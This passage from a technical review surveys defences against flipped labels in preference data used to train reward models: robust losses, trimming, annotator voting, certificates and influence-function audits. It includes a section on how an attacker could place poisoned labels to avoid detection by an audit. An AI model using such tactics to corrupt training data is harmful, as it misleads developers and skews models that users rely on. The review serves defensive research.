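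On the chatbot safety data, with only 0.3% of labels flipped, none of the defences tested had a significant effect, though Meta-Sift was left out there because it takes too much computation. ALIBI did best elsewhere. On the shopping data with 10% of labels flipped, it cut the success rate of promotion attacks from 100% to about 60% and that of demotion attacks to about 40%. It also helped with two of the three robots. The spectral filter did little anywhere, and discarding badly fitted pairs helped noticeably only in the Atari games.

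Wu and colleagues gave that third defence an unrealistic advantage by letting it discard one and a half times as many pairs as the attacker had flipped, since a real developer wouldn't know how many were flipped. It still failed, probably because a flexible network can fit false labels well, sometimes better than it fits correct labels on difficult pairs.

### R3M and other robust losses

A robust loss keeps every pair but changes how much each one affects training. Lecué and Lerasle point out that choosing the model with the fewest misclassified examples would be naturally robust, since one bad example can change a model's error count by at most one. Finding that model is NP-hard, so researchers look for losses that are easier to minimise.

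Bukharin, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, give every label its own correction. Their method, R3M, adds a number δᵢ to pair i's score gap gᵢ in the Bradley–Terry formula and charges a penalty of c for each unit of correction. When a label contradicts the model strongly enough, paying the penalty is cheaper than fitting the label. The best correction is

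δᵢ = max(log(1/c − 1) − gᵢ, 0).

Substituting this into the training step shows that R3M caps each pair's weight qᵢ at c. In the egg example, setting c = 0.3 leaves the uncorrupted label's step at 0.15 and cuts the flipped label's step from 0.85 to 0.3.

Capping qᵢ does not help a heavily regularised head, where every qᵢ is close to one half. A cap well above one half never applies, and a cap well below it gives every pair the same weight, which makes the head a centroid model.

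R3M's guarantee is also weaker than it first appears. Bukharin and colleagues bound the squared error in the rewards by a constant times

(4s + Cm)/n,

where s is the number of corrupted labels, m is the number of prompt–answer combinations and C is another constant. The error vanishes in large datasets only if s grows more slowly than n. Ten bad labels in 100 and 100 in 10,000 would fit that pattern, but a firm with 5% dishonest staff produces 5% bad labels at any size.

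Another problem with the theorem is that it sets the penalty to a value corresponding to c = 1, where every correction is zero. The guarantee therefore covers ordinary logistic regression with bounded rewards just as well as R3M.

The experiments are more encouraging. In simulated robot tasks, Bukharin and colleagues flipped the labels on the pairs with the largest true difference in reward, which is close to what an attacker might do. With 6.25% of the labels flipped, the Ant robot reached 88% of the ideal score under ordinary training and 92% under R3M. With 25% flipped, both methods did poorly, reaching 21% and 26%.

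Llama 2 7B was also trained on human preference data with no added errors, using either R3M or ordinary direct preference optimisation. The R3M model's answers beat the starting model's in 64% of dialogue comparisons, against 60% for direct preference optimisation, and in 62% of summarisation comparisons, against 58%. So R3M did not lower the win rate here, although with 800 test prompts each figure has a standard error of nearly two points. R3M applied corrections to 1.2% of the dialogue labels and 10.8% of the summarisation labels.

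Other losses assume that errors are random and occur at a known rate ε. Xu and colleagues compare two of them by the weight they give each pair. cDPO subtracts ε from the usual weight, and rDPO adds ε/(1 − 2ε). At ε = 0.3, rDPO adds 0.75 to every pair, including those the model already fits perfectly. This magnifies whatever most of the labels have in common, which helps if the errors cancel out but does harm if an attacker chose them to point the same way. In a heavily regularised head, both losses again weight the pairs almost equally.

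Xu and colleagues' own loss estimates a separate flip probability for each pair. The pair's weight falls to zero when that probability is one half, and above one half the loss treats the label as reversed. A hundred labels would provide very little data for estimating those probabilities.

Mukhoty, Dey and Kar (2022), in *Corruption-tolerant Algorithms for Generalized Linear Models*, weight each example by how likely its label is under the current model. They start with nearly equal weights and let them diverge gradually, because a model that starts close to the attacker's version would give the false labels the most weight. They report that earlier methods for generalized linear models tolerated only about √n corrupted labels out of n. Their method can tolerate a fixed share of corrupted labels in ordinary regression, and they also tested it on logistic regression. The proof for ordinary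 regression needs at least about d log d examples for d features. Ignoring constants, that is about 34,000 labels for an embedding of 4,096 numbers.

A different approach uses the redundancy in repeated comparisons. If people compare every answer in a set with every other, the results form a table with a simple mathematical structure, and a few false entries stand out because they don't fit it. *CURATRON* (Nguyen, Naresh and Tulabandhula, 2024) proves that its method can repair such a table even if an attacker corrupts a fixed share of each answer's comparisons. But for Bradley–Terry preferences the guaranteed share is less than one comparison in 1,024, and a typical preference dataset compares each answer with only one or a few others.

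### Trimming the pairs that could do most harm

In their 2026 paper on robust training, Yang and colleagues defend against false labels with Trim-K, which removes the K pairs with the longest difference vectors, whether or not their labels were flipped. Soft-Trim-K keeps those pairs but gives them less weight. The guarantee holds only if K is at least the number of flipped labels.

They tested both on 160,000 Reddit pairs with 30% of the labels flipped, which they described as a severe stress test. The table gives the KL divergence between the trained model's choices and those of a model trained on uncorrupted labels. The divergence is zero when the two agree. Some versions add a penalty for moving away from the starting model. WDPO is an older loss designed for changes in the population of users.

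| Training method | No flips | Random flips | Flips of the longest vectors | Targeted attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0 | 0.041 | 0.155 | 0.289 |
| Ordinary, with penalty | 0.069 | 0.087 | 0.109 | 0.130 |
| Trim-K | 0 | 0.039 | 0.018 | 0.335 |
| Trim-K, with penalty | 0.069 | 0.092 | 0.080 | 0.118 |
| Soft-Trim-K | 0 | 0.037 | 0.064 | 0.320 |
| Soft-Trim-K, with penalty | 0.069 | 0.089 | 0.093 | 0.123 |
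| rDPO | 0 | 0.010 | 0.304 | 1.079 |
| WDPO | 0.096 | 0.098 | 0.101 | 0.103 |

rDPO removes three quarters of the damage from random flips and almost quadruples the damage from the targeted attack. A developer who tested it only on random errors would choose the worst defence in the table against a clever attacker.

Trim-K works very well when the attacker flips exactly the pairs it removes. The targeted attack chose pairs by the direction of their difference vectors rather than their length, and Trim-K removed only 42% of the flipped pairs. Trim-K alone did slightly worse than no defence because it also removed honest labels. Most of the improvement against this attack came from the penalty, and adding trimming reduced the distance by another 9%.

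WDPO's row is nearly flat because that method ends up about as far from the target with honest labels as with corrupted ones.

The zeros for Trim-K without flips depend on the developer knowing that no labels were flipped. When Yang and colleagues set K to 48,000 on uncorrupted data, the distance rose to 0.018 for Trim-K and 0.007 for Soft-Trim-K. In smaller tests on 6,000 pairs, they tried a targeted attack on only 5% of the labels. On HH-RLHF, ordinary training ended 0.015 from the target and every version with the penalty ended 0.039 away, so the defence did more harm than the attack. The ordering was the same on the other two datasets.

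Trim-K does little to protect a few-shot model whose difference vectors have similar lengths. If it removes the five longest of 100, the attacker can flip five of the remaining 95 pairs instead.

### One vote per annotator

Median-of-means can group labels by annotator instead of at random, so that a malicious annotator can corrupt only one group. In the running example, ten people supplied ten labels each. Suppose each person's average contribution counts as one vote and a coin toss settles ties. The table compares the chance of a wrong verdict under this vote and under the plain average, when the developer assigns pairs at random.

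| Malicious annotators | Average of all labels | One vote per annotator |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 6% |
| 1 | 15% | 13% |
| 2 | 51% | 24% |
| 3 | 88% | 43% |

Voting halves the risk from two malicious annotators, but does four percentage points worse when everyone is honest. It would be a poor defense against someone who could alter any label in the database, because about three flips would then be enough to move the reward model. Like a cap on labels, voting relies on each account belonging to a different person. Wu and colleagues note that only 70 annotators supplied their safety dataset of about 330,000 pairs, so four of them could have corrupted nearly 6% of it.

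In *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) study annotators who lie to bring the model closer to their own tastes. They prove that one such annotator can ruin an existing method that maximises everyone's average reward, by exaggerating a preference about a feature that nobody cares about.

A rule is strategyproof if no annotator can gain by lying. But with k annotators, any strictly strategyproof rule can end up with only 1/k of the best achievable average reward. The proof uses a classic voting theorem, which says that such a rule must either always follow one fixed voter or always choose between the same two options.

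Kleine Buening and colleagues therefore settle for limiting what annotators can gain by lying, without eliminating it. Their method fits a separate reward model to each annotator's labels, takes the median of each weight across annotators, and then uses a cautious estimate of the result to choose the language model's behaviour. Under some further assumptions, the most an annotator can gain by lying shrinks in proportion to √(d/n), where d is the number of features and n is the number of labels per person. With 4,096 features and ten labels per person, the square root is about 20, which is far too large for a useful guarantee. The method suits projects in which each person labels thousands of pairs.

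Taking the median doesn't always make annotators report honestly. In *Online Learning from Strategic Human Feedback in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2024), annotators report in each round how strongly they prefer an answer, and the system uses the median report. Annotators can gain by misreporting, and the total error can grow in proportion to the number of rounds even if one annotator is always right.

### Certificates from a vote among models

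Voting can also provide a robustness certificate for models that are too complicated to analyse. The developer splits the labelled pairs into ten parts, trains a separate model on each part, and lets the ten models vote on every verdict. Each label affects only one model, so k flipped labels can change at most k votes on each verdict.

If the vote is 10–0, any four flips leave at least a 6–4 majority. The same is true of three flips at 9–1, two at 8–2 and one at 7–3, but a 6–4 vote guarantees nothing because one flip could produce a tie. The split must not depend on the labels, or a single flip could move other pairs between parts. *FCert* (Wang, Zou and Jia, 2024) describes this method, which uses a hash function to divide the data, and a related one called bagging, which trains each model on a random sample instead.

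For a centroid model, voting is worse than the plain average. In the running example, the vote would typically split about 7–3, which guarantees the verdict against one flipped label, while the exact count for the plain average guarantees it against four. Even without an attack, voting raises the chance of a wrong verdict from 2.3% to 6%.

An activation reward model is a better candidate, because it needs few examples and no other certificate covers its choice of attention heads. Going by its RewardBench scores, a developer with 130 labels could train ten models on 13 labels each and lose only about one point of accuracy per model. If all ten agreed, flipping any four labels would not change the majority verdict. Each model would have to choose its attention heads using only its own 13 labels and a fixed random seed, and nobody has tested how well that works.

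If each part holds one annotator's labels, the same arithmetic protects against corrupt annotators. An 8–2 vote has the same outcome no matter how any two annotators change their labels.

FCert certifies few-shot classifiers without splitting the data. The usual approach averages each class's examples and picks the class with the nearest average, but a single extreme example can shift that average a long way. FCert instead measures the distance from the new item to every example in a class, drops the largest and smallest distances, and averages the rest.

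Suppose the distances from a new item to three examples of one class are 0.8, 0.9 and 1.0, and the distances to three examples of another are 1.3, 1.4 and 1.5. FCert drops the highest and lowest distance in each class, compares the remaining 0.9 with 1.4, and picks the first class. If an attacker replaces one example in each class with anything else, the first figure can't rise above 1.0 and the second can't fall below 1.3, so FCert still picks the first class. This protection can hold only while fewer than half of a class's examples are corrupted. Wang and colleagues tested FCert on three image datasets and found that, without an attack, it was as accurate as existing few-shot methods.

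The certificate depends on the gap between 1.0 and 1.3, and preference data rarely have such a gap. Preferred and rejected answers mostly overlap in embedding space, so the two sets of distances would overlap as well. Each flipped label also puts a wrong example into both classes. FCert would work better for a reward model that separates clearly different kinds of answer, such as refusals and instructions for making a weapon, than for one that chooses between two reasonable explanations of how long to boil an egg.

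## Auditing labels by their influence

A robust estimator can only reweigh the labels it receives. A trusted person who labels a pair again adds new evidence, but trusted people have limited time, so it matters which labels they check. An influence audit sends them to the labels that could do the most damage:

1. The developer chooses the verdicts to protect.
2. For each verdict, the developer ranks the labels by influence, here the estimated change in the score gap if someone reversed that label.
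3. Trusted people label the pairs at the top of the list again, without seeing the original labels.
4. The developer corrects the labels that turn out to be wrong and refits the model.
5. The developer recounts the flips needed to reverse each verdict, leaving out the labels that trusted people have checked.

If a plausible attacker could still manage that many flips, the trusted people carry on down the list.

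### Ten checks in a set of a hundred

Suppose an attacker flips the five most influential of the 100 labels in the running example. The total falls from 20 to about −2, so the model now prefers the wrong answer. The developer doesn't need to know this to rank the labels by how strongly each one supports whichever answer the model currently prefers.

The five false labels contribute about 2.7, 2.3, 2.1, 2.0 and 1.9 toward the wrong answer. The strongest honest labels that also support it contribute about 2.3, 1.9 and 1.7. All five false labels therefore typically rank in the top seven, and checking the top ten finds all five in about 95% of datasets. Ten random checks would find 0.5 false labels on average. In a set of 1,000 labels with 43 well-chosen flips, checking the top 60 or so typically finds every flip, while 60 random checks find two or three.

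Checking labels is useful even if they are all honest, because a label that trusted people have confirmed can't be one an attacker flipped. The table starts from the honest version of the running example.

| Most influential labels checked and confirmed | Flips among the other labels needed to reverse the verdict |
|---|---|
| 0 | 5 |
| 10 | 8 |
| 20 | 12 |
| 30 | No number is enough |

After 30 checks, the positive contributions of the other 70 labels add up to slightly less than half the total, so the verdict would stay the same even if all 70 were false. This is a stronger guarantee than a flip count because the developer no longer has to estimate how many labels might be corrupted. Confirming 30 randomly chosen labels instead would leave the flip count at 5.

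The audit is a poor way to find careless mistakes. If someone flips five labels at random, the verdict usually stays the same, and the ten labels that most support it include an average of only about 0.2 flipped labels. Ten random checks would find more, because labels that support a correct verdict are more likely than average to be right. The mistakes the audit misses have little effect on the verdict, but a random sample is better for estimating the overall error rate.

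### The influence function

For a trained model, the ranking comes from a formula that statisticians developed in the 1970s to study outliers. Min, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, apply it to reward models. In this reference's notation, the influence of pair i on a quantity f is

Iᵢ = −∇f · H⁻¹∇ℓᵢ.

Here ℓᵢ is the training loss on pair i, and its gradient ∇ℓᵢ shows how that loss changes with each model weight. H is the Hessian, a matrix that describes how steeply the average training loss curves in each direction. Multiplying the gradient by the inverse of H converts it into a movement of the model weights, which is smaller in directions where the loss curves more steeply. ∇f shows how f changes with each model weight. The whole expression is the rate at which f changes as pair i counts for more in training. Removing the pair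 takes away its 1/n share of the average loss, so f changes by about −Iᵢ/n.

To protect a verdict, f should be the score gap w · t, and ∇f is then t. For a linear reward head, removing pair i changes the gap by about

−(1/n) qᵢ t · H⁻¹dᵢ,

while flipping its label changes the gap by about

−(1/n) t · H⁻¹dᵢ.

An audit should use the second formula, because the aim is to find labels that somebody may have reversed, and the first would hide those with a small qᵢ. *Quantifying and Mitigating the Impact of Label Errors on Model Disparity Metrics* (Adebayo, Hall and colleagues, 2023) also distinguishes between the influence of an example and the influence of its label. Its general formula for the label's influence reduces to the second formula here when the model is a linear head.

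For a centroid model the formula is exact. The average difference vector is the w that minimises ½|w|² minus the average of w · dᵢ. This loss has a curvature of 1 in every direction for any set of labels, so H is the identity matrix. Flipping a label changes its pair's gradient by 2dᵢ, so the score gap changes by −2dᵢ · t/n. Ranking the labels by this change gives the same order used to count flips.

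A heavily regularised head is almost as simple. In the earlier example with λ = 10, the curvature lies between 10 and about 10.2 in every direction, so dividing by it hardly changes the ranking. With lighter regularisation the estimate gets worse, especially when the developer adds up the effects of several flips. The sets of labels that Yang, Xu and Yu found in this way often failed to change the prediction after retraining, so the audit refits the model instead of relying on the estimate.

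Many researchers let f be the loss on a set of trusted examples. *Which Influence Are We Estimating?* (2026) finds that this default often isn't the best choice for detecting wrong labels. This loss also doesn't measure what matters here, since a label can have a large effect on a particular verdict and almost none on the average loss.

A linear head trained on a few hundred pairs needs no approximation or gradient compression, but the Hessian of a full language model is far too large to compute. Min and colleagues trained 42 million parameters of their reward model, so the matrix would have 42 million rows and columns. They use an approximation that needs only dot products between gradients, and they compress each gradient from 160 megabytes to 256 kilobytes. For 100,000 pairs, preparing the gradients took about 11 hours, and calculating influence then took 92 seconds.

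### Leaderboards that depend on a few votes

The leaderboard work mentioned earlier uses nearly the same procedure. A Bradley–Terry leaderboard is a linear reward head whose difference vectors have 1 for the winning model, −1 for the losing model and 0 elsewhere. Huang and colleagues rank the votes by their estimated influence on the gap between two models, remove the most influential ones, refit the scores and check whether the order has changed. Checking about 50,000 votes takes less than three minutes on a laptop.

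| Leaderboard | Judges | Votes | Removals that change the top model | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | People | 57,477 | 2 | 0.003% |
| Chatbot Arena | AI | 49,938 | 9 | 0.02% |
| Vision Arena | People | 29,845 | 28 | 0.09% |
| Webdev Arena | People | 10,501 | 18 | 0.17% |
| Search Arena | People | 24,469 | 61 | 0.25% |
| MT-bench | AI | 2,400 | 40 | 1.7% |
| MT-bench | People | 3,355 | 92 | 2.7% |

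These are upper limits. Refitting confirms that each set of removals works, but the search can miss smaller sets.

Removing votes at random has much less effect. When Huang and colleagues removed a random 1% of Chatbot Arena's human votes, about 575, the top model stayed the same in 77 of 100 trials. On every other leaderboard they tested, it stayed the same in all 100. Chatbot Arena also publishes a ranking that treats models as tied when their confidence intervals overlap, but removing 29 influential votes still changed which models shared first place.

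The same search identifies which votes to inspect. For Chatbot Arena there were only two, and the language model GPT-5.1 judged that a typical user might not make either choice. The voters may still have sincerely preferred the weaker model's answer. But a leaderboard's operator can read two votes in a few minutes, and would then know that the top place depends on them.

### Finding biased labels in a reward model

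Min and colleagues ran the most thorough test on reward models. They took 15,000 pairs from the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF and flipped 6.56% of the labels, about 980, so that the longer answer won. In a second dataset, they flipped 4.17%, about 630, so that the more sycophantic answer won. They then trained a reward model based on Llama-3-8B on each dataset and ranked the labels by how much each one increased the loss on a trusted set. The trusted set for length held 2,629 pairs in which the preferred answer was shorter, and the one for sycophancy held 171 pairs in which the preferred answer was less sycophantic.

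They measured success by the chance that a randomly chosen flipped label ranks above a randomly chosen unflipped one, so guessing scores 0.5.

| Ranking method | Length | Sycophancy |
|---|---|---|
| Influence | 0.800 | 0.711 |
| Model's confidence in the label | 0.616 | 0.585 |
| Model's uncertainty between the answers | 0.589 | 0.533 |
| Distance from the trusted examples | 0.576 | 0.560 |
| Distance from the nearest trusted examples | 0.582 | 0.533 |

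Influence also found more of the flipped labels than two then-current chatbots that judged which answer was more helpful. At the same false-alarm rate, it found 5 percentage points more of the length flips than GPT-4o and 26 points more than Gemini 1.5 Pro. For sycophancy, it found 15 and 12 points more, respectively.

Even with a score of 0.8, an auditor would have to check about 5,500 of the 15,000 labels to find four fifths of the length flips. About one in seven of the checked labels would be flipped, compared with one in 15 if the auditor checked at random. For sycophancy, the auditor would have to check more than half the dataset. The audit in the worked example did much better because the attacker flipped only the most influential labels. Min and colleagues chose which labels to flip by the answers' length or sycophancy, regardless of influence, so many of their flips probably had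 little effect and ranked low.

Results on real labels were better. Min and colleagues ranked the labels in the original dataset, with no added flips, and four reviewers compared the answers again without seeing those labels. With the length test's trusted set, the reviewers disagreed with 47 of the 100 highest-ranked labels and called 15 ties. In a random 100, they disagreed with 13 and called 18 ties. With the sycophancy test's trusted set, they disagreed with 55 of the 100 highest-ranked labels and 33 of a random 100.

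Studies in other fields found similar results. Adebayo and colleagues flipped between 10% and 30% of labels at random in several datasets and checked the top 50 labels in each method's ranking. Ranking by influence identified false labels 10–40% better than the alternatives. Ranking by training loss did badly, possibly because the models had memorised the false labels. In *Detecting labeling bias using influence functions*, Jørgensen, Weng and Bigdeli (2026) flipped 20% of one class's labels in a set of medical images, and the mislabelled images consistently had higher influence scores.

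### How many trusted pairs, and whose?

Auditing one verdict requires trusted people to relabel the pairs at the top of the list, but no trusted reference set. In the running example, relabelling ten pairs is usually enough to find the worst attack, and relabelling 30 is enough to rule out any attack.

An audit for a general bias needs a reference set, but the set can be small. In Min and colleagues' tests, performance stopped improving at about 50 trusted pairs for length and 100 for sycophancy. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) similarly reports that, for language models trained on harmful advice, rankings were almost equally useful with 22, 36 or 44 test questions.

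For a few-shot model, though, 50 to 100 trusted pairs may be as many as the whole training set. A developer with 100 trusted labels could just fit the model to those. A centroid model trained on only 50 would get the running example's verdict wrong about 8% of the time, compared with 2% for 100 honest labels, so a developer with 50 can still gain from auditing the untrusted labels and using both sets.

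The content of the trusted pairs matters more than their number. When Min and colleagues replaced trusted pairs that favoured short answers with pairs that favoured long ones, the score for finding length flips fell from 0.800 to 0.202. The ranking was then nearly reversed, so an auditor working from the top would mostly check unflipped labels. An attacker who controls the trusted set could use the audit to protect false labels. Trusted pairs from a different dataset, HelpSteer2, also favoured short answers but scored 0.620, only slightly better than the simpler methods. The trusted pairs should therefore resemble the training pairs.

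A developer can also follow the trusted set too closely. Min and colleagues reversed the 9.84% of labels that ranked highest, one and a half times as many as they had flipped. Accuracy on the pairs favouring short answers rose from 49.9% to 64.1%, above the 58.5% of a model trained on the original labels. Accuracy on the pairs favouring long answers fell from 44.9% to 38.1%, below that model's 41.8%. The audit had replaced a bias towards long answers with one towards short answers. These accuracies are hard to interpret, because even the model trained on the original labels got only about 49% of the two sets combined right, no better than chance.

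Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding Valuable Preference Data for Large Language Model Alignment*, found a similar limit. They divided 5,000 pairs into thirds by how well each pair agreed with 3,000 validation pairs, and continued training a language model on each third. The third that agreed least made the model worse, the third that agreed most made it overfit, and the middle third worked best. So a developer shouldn't keep only the labels that agree most strongly with the trusted set.

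### Verdicts nobody thought to protect

An audit protects only the verdicts on its list. If two verdicts depend on unrelated directions in the embedding, the labels that most influence the first are no more likely than other labels to influence the second. Ten checks aimed at the wrong verdict would find an average of 0.5 false labels, the same as ten random checks.

Auditing a small dataset for many verdicts means checking most of its labels. In the running example, the ten most influential labels for each of ten unrelated verdicts cover about 65 of the 100 labels, and at that point the trusted people may as well relabel all of them. Influence audits save more work on datasets of several hundred labels or more, or where only an expensive expert can judge the answers.

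Verdicts on unusual prompts belong on the list because fewer labels affect them. Adebayo and colleagues found that randomly flipping even 5% of training labels noticeably changed how well a model's confidence matched its accuracy for the smallest groups of people in their data, while larger groups were less affected.

A developer can audit for a general property instead of listing verdicts, by using the average score gap over a set of test pairs in the formula in place of a single verdict. Shi and colleagues ranked pairs by internal features related to safety, a ranking they had also used to choose which labels to flip. Discarding a small number of the pairs that most favoured unsafe answers improved the reward model's safety accuracy. But this doesn't help against an attack on a property that nobody measured, such as a preference for a certain brand of saucepan.

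### Hiding flips from the auditor

An attacker who expects an audit can avoid the top of the list. In the running example, the ten honest labels that most strongly support the wrong answer contribute between 1.1 and 2.3 each. If the attacker flips only labels that contribute less than 1.1, those ten honest labels fill the top ten places, and an auditor who stops there finds no false labels, but the attacker then needs about 11 flips instead of 5 to reverse the verdict.

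Checking the 20 most influential labels makes flipped labels much harder to hide. The labels with too little influence to be checked have a combined influence of only about 8, and the attacker needs more than 10. The attacker would therefore have to use some flips as decoys to take up places among the 20. The smallest workable attack takes about 21 flips, and the auditor would find about eight of them, which would be a good reason to check more labels.

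After 11 hidden flips, the total is only just below zero, so the recount gives a flip count of 1, meaning one more flip would reverse the verdict again. A developer who sees that count on an important verdict has no reason to stop after ten checks. To make the false verdict look secure, the attacker would have to flip more labels.

Annotators who can't choose their pairs can't make this trade-off. If two of the ten annotators are malicious, they flip about 12 labels between them, some with large contributions and some with small ones. Ten checks find about three of the 12, and correcting those three brings the total from about zero back to about 10. The developer can also see who supplied the false labels and check the rest of their work.

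### Influential labels that are honest

Five of the ten labels in the worked audit were honest. They ranked high because their annotators disagreed with most others about an influential pair. If the developer reversed all ten without asking anyone, the total would rise to about 38, nearly twice what the honest labels support, and the model would lose some honest dissenters' opinions.

An audit of HH-RLHF suggests that influence alone is a poor sign of error. In *First-Order In-Context Shapley*, Song, Watson and colleagues (2026) compared each of the dataset's 160,800 training pairs with the 15 pairs whose prompts were most similar. They gave a language model each neighbour and its label as an example, and measured how much this changed the probability of the tested pair's label. They then had Gemini 3.1 Pro compare each of the 8,500 pairs with the most extreme scores in either direction with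 the neighbour that contradicted it most. It found 32.4% of the flagged labels faulty, against 14.9% of randomly chosen ones.

That score measures how much a pair's neighbours affect it. When Song and colleagues instead ranked pairs by how much they affected their neighbours, which is closer to what an influence function measures, the top-ranked pairs contained no more errors than a random sample. Min and colleagues' ranking did find errors, probably because it compared labels with a trusted set. A label's influence on a verdict shows how much harm the label could do if it were false, but is little evidence of whether it is false.

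It therefore makes sense to choose which labels experts check by both the uncertainty of each label and its effect on the final score, as Lin, Krever and colleagues (2026) do in *Not All Mislabels Are Equal*. Their statistical guarantees hold no matter when the auditor stops. The method reduced the expert work needed on wildlife records from Kenya, but they haven't tested it on preference data. For preference labels, an annotator's past error rate could be used to estimate the uncertainty. In an earlier study, Peters and colleagues found that checking the most likely errors first made audits of music search ratings 40% more efficient.

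Checkers also disagree with honest annotators. Suppose they disagree on 28% of pairs, the rate at which people disagreed about summaries. If the verdict is correct and they check only the ten labels that most support it, every disagreement counts against the verdict, and the total falls from 20 to about 9. Also checking the ten labels that most oppose the verdict brings the total back to about 18. This doubles the work, but an audit of only the supporting labels could weaken verdicts that nobody had attacked.

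Disagreement remains when AI models replace the trusted people. Song and colleagues had three models from different companies judge flagged pairs from the HH-RLHF test set, and any two agreed on only 60–68% of them. Gemini 3.1 Pro confirmed 191 errors, but all three models confirmed only 38. Correcting the errors Gemini found in the training set raised a retrained model's accuracy by about half a percentage point.

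Asking annotators for reasons may help separate dissent from carelessness. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) examines a hate-speech dataset in which annotators highlighted the words behind each decision. Pairs of annotators who chose different labels highlighted much the same words as pairs who agreed, which suggests that they read the post carefully but disagreed about what counts as hate speech. *NUTMEG* (2025) uses a statistical model that allows each group of annotators to have its own correct answer and tries to identify only the labels from people who weren't paying attention. The model would need more labels per group than most few-shot datasets contain.

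A developer who can't tell whether an unusual label is a mistake could keep the pair and ask more people to label it. Song and colleagues take a similar precaution with unusual prompts. Their method never deletes the 1.5% of pairs whose prompts are most isolated, because a prompt with no close neighbours can look contradictory just because its topic is different. The rule left only 39 of the 3,873 confirmed errors in the training set.
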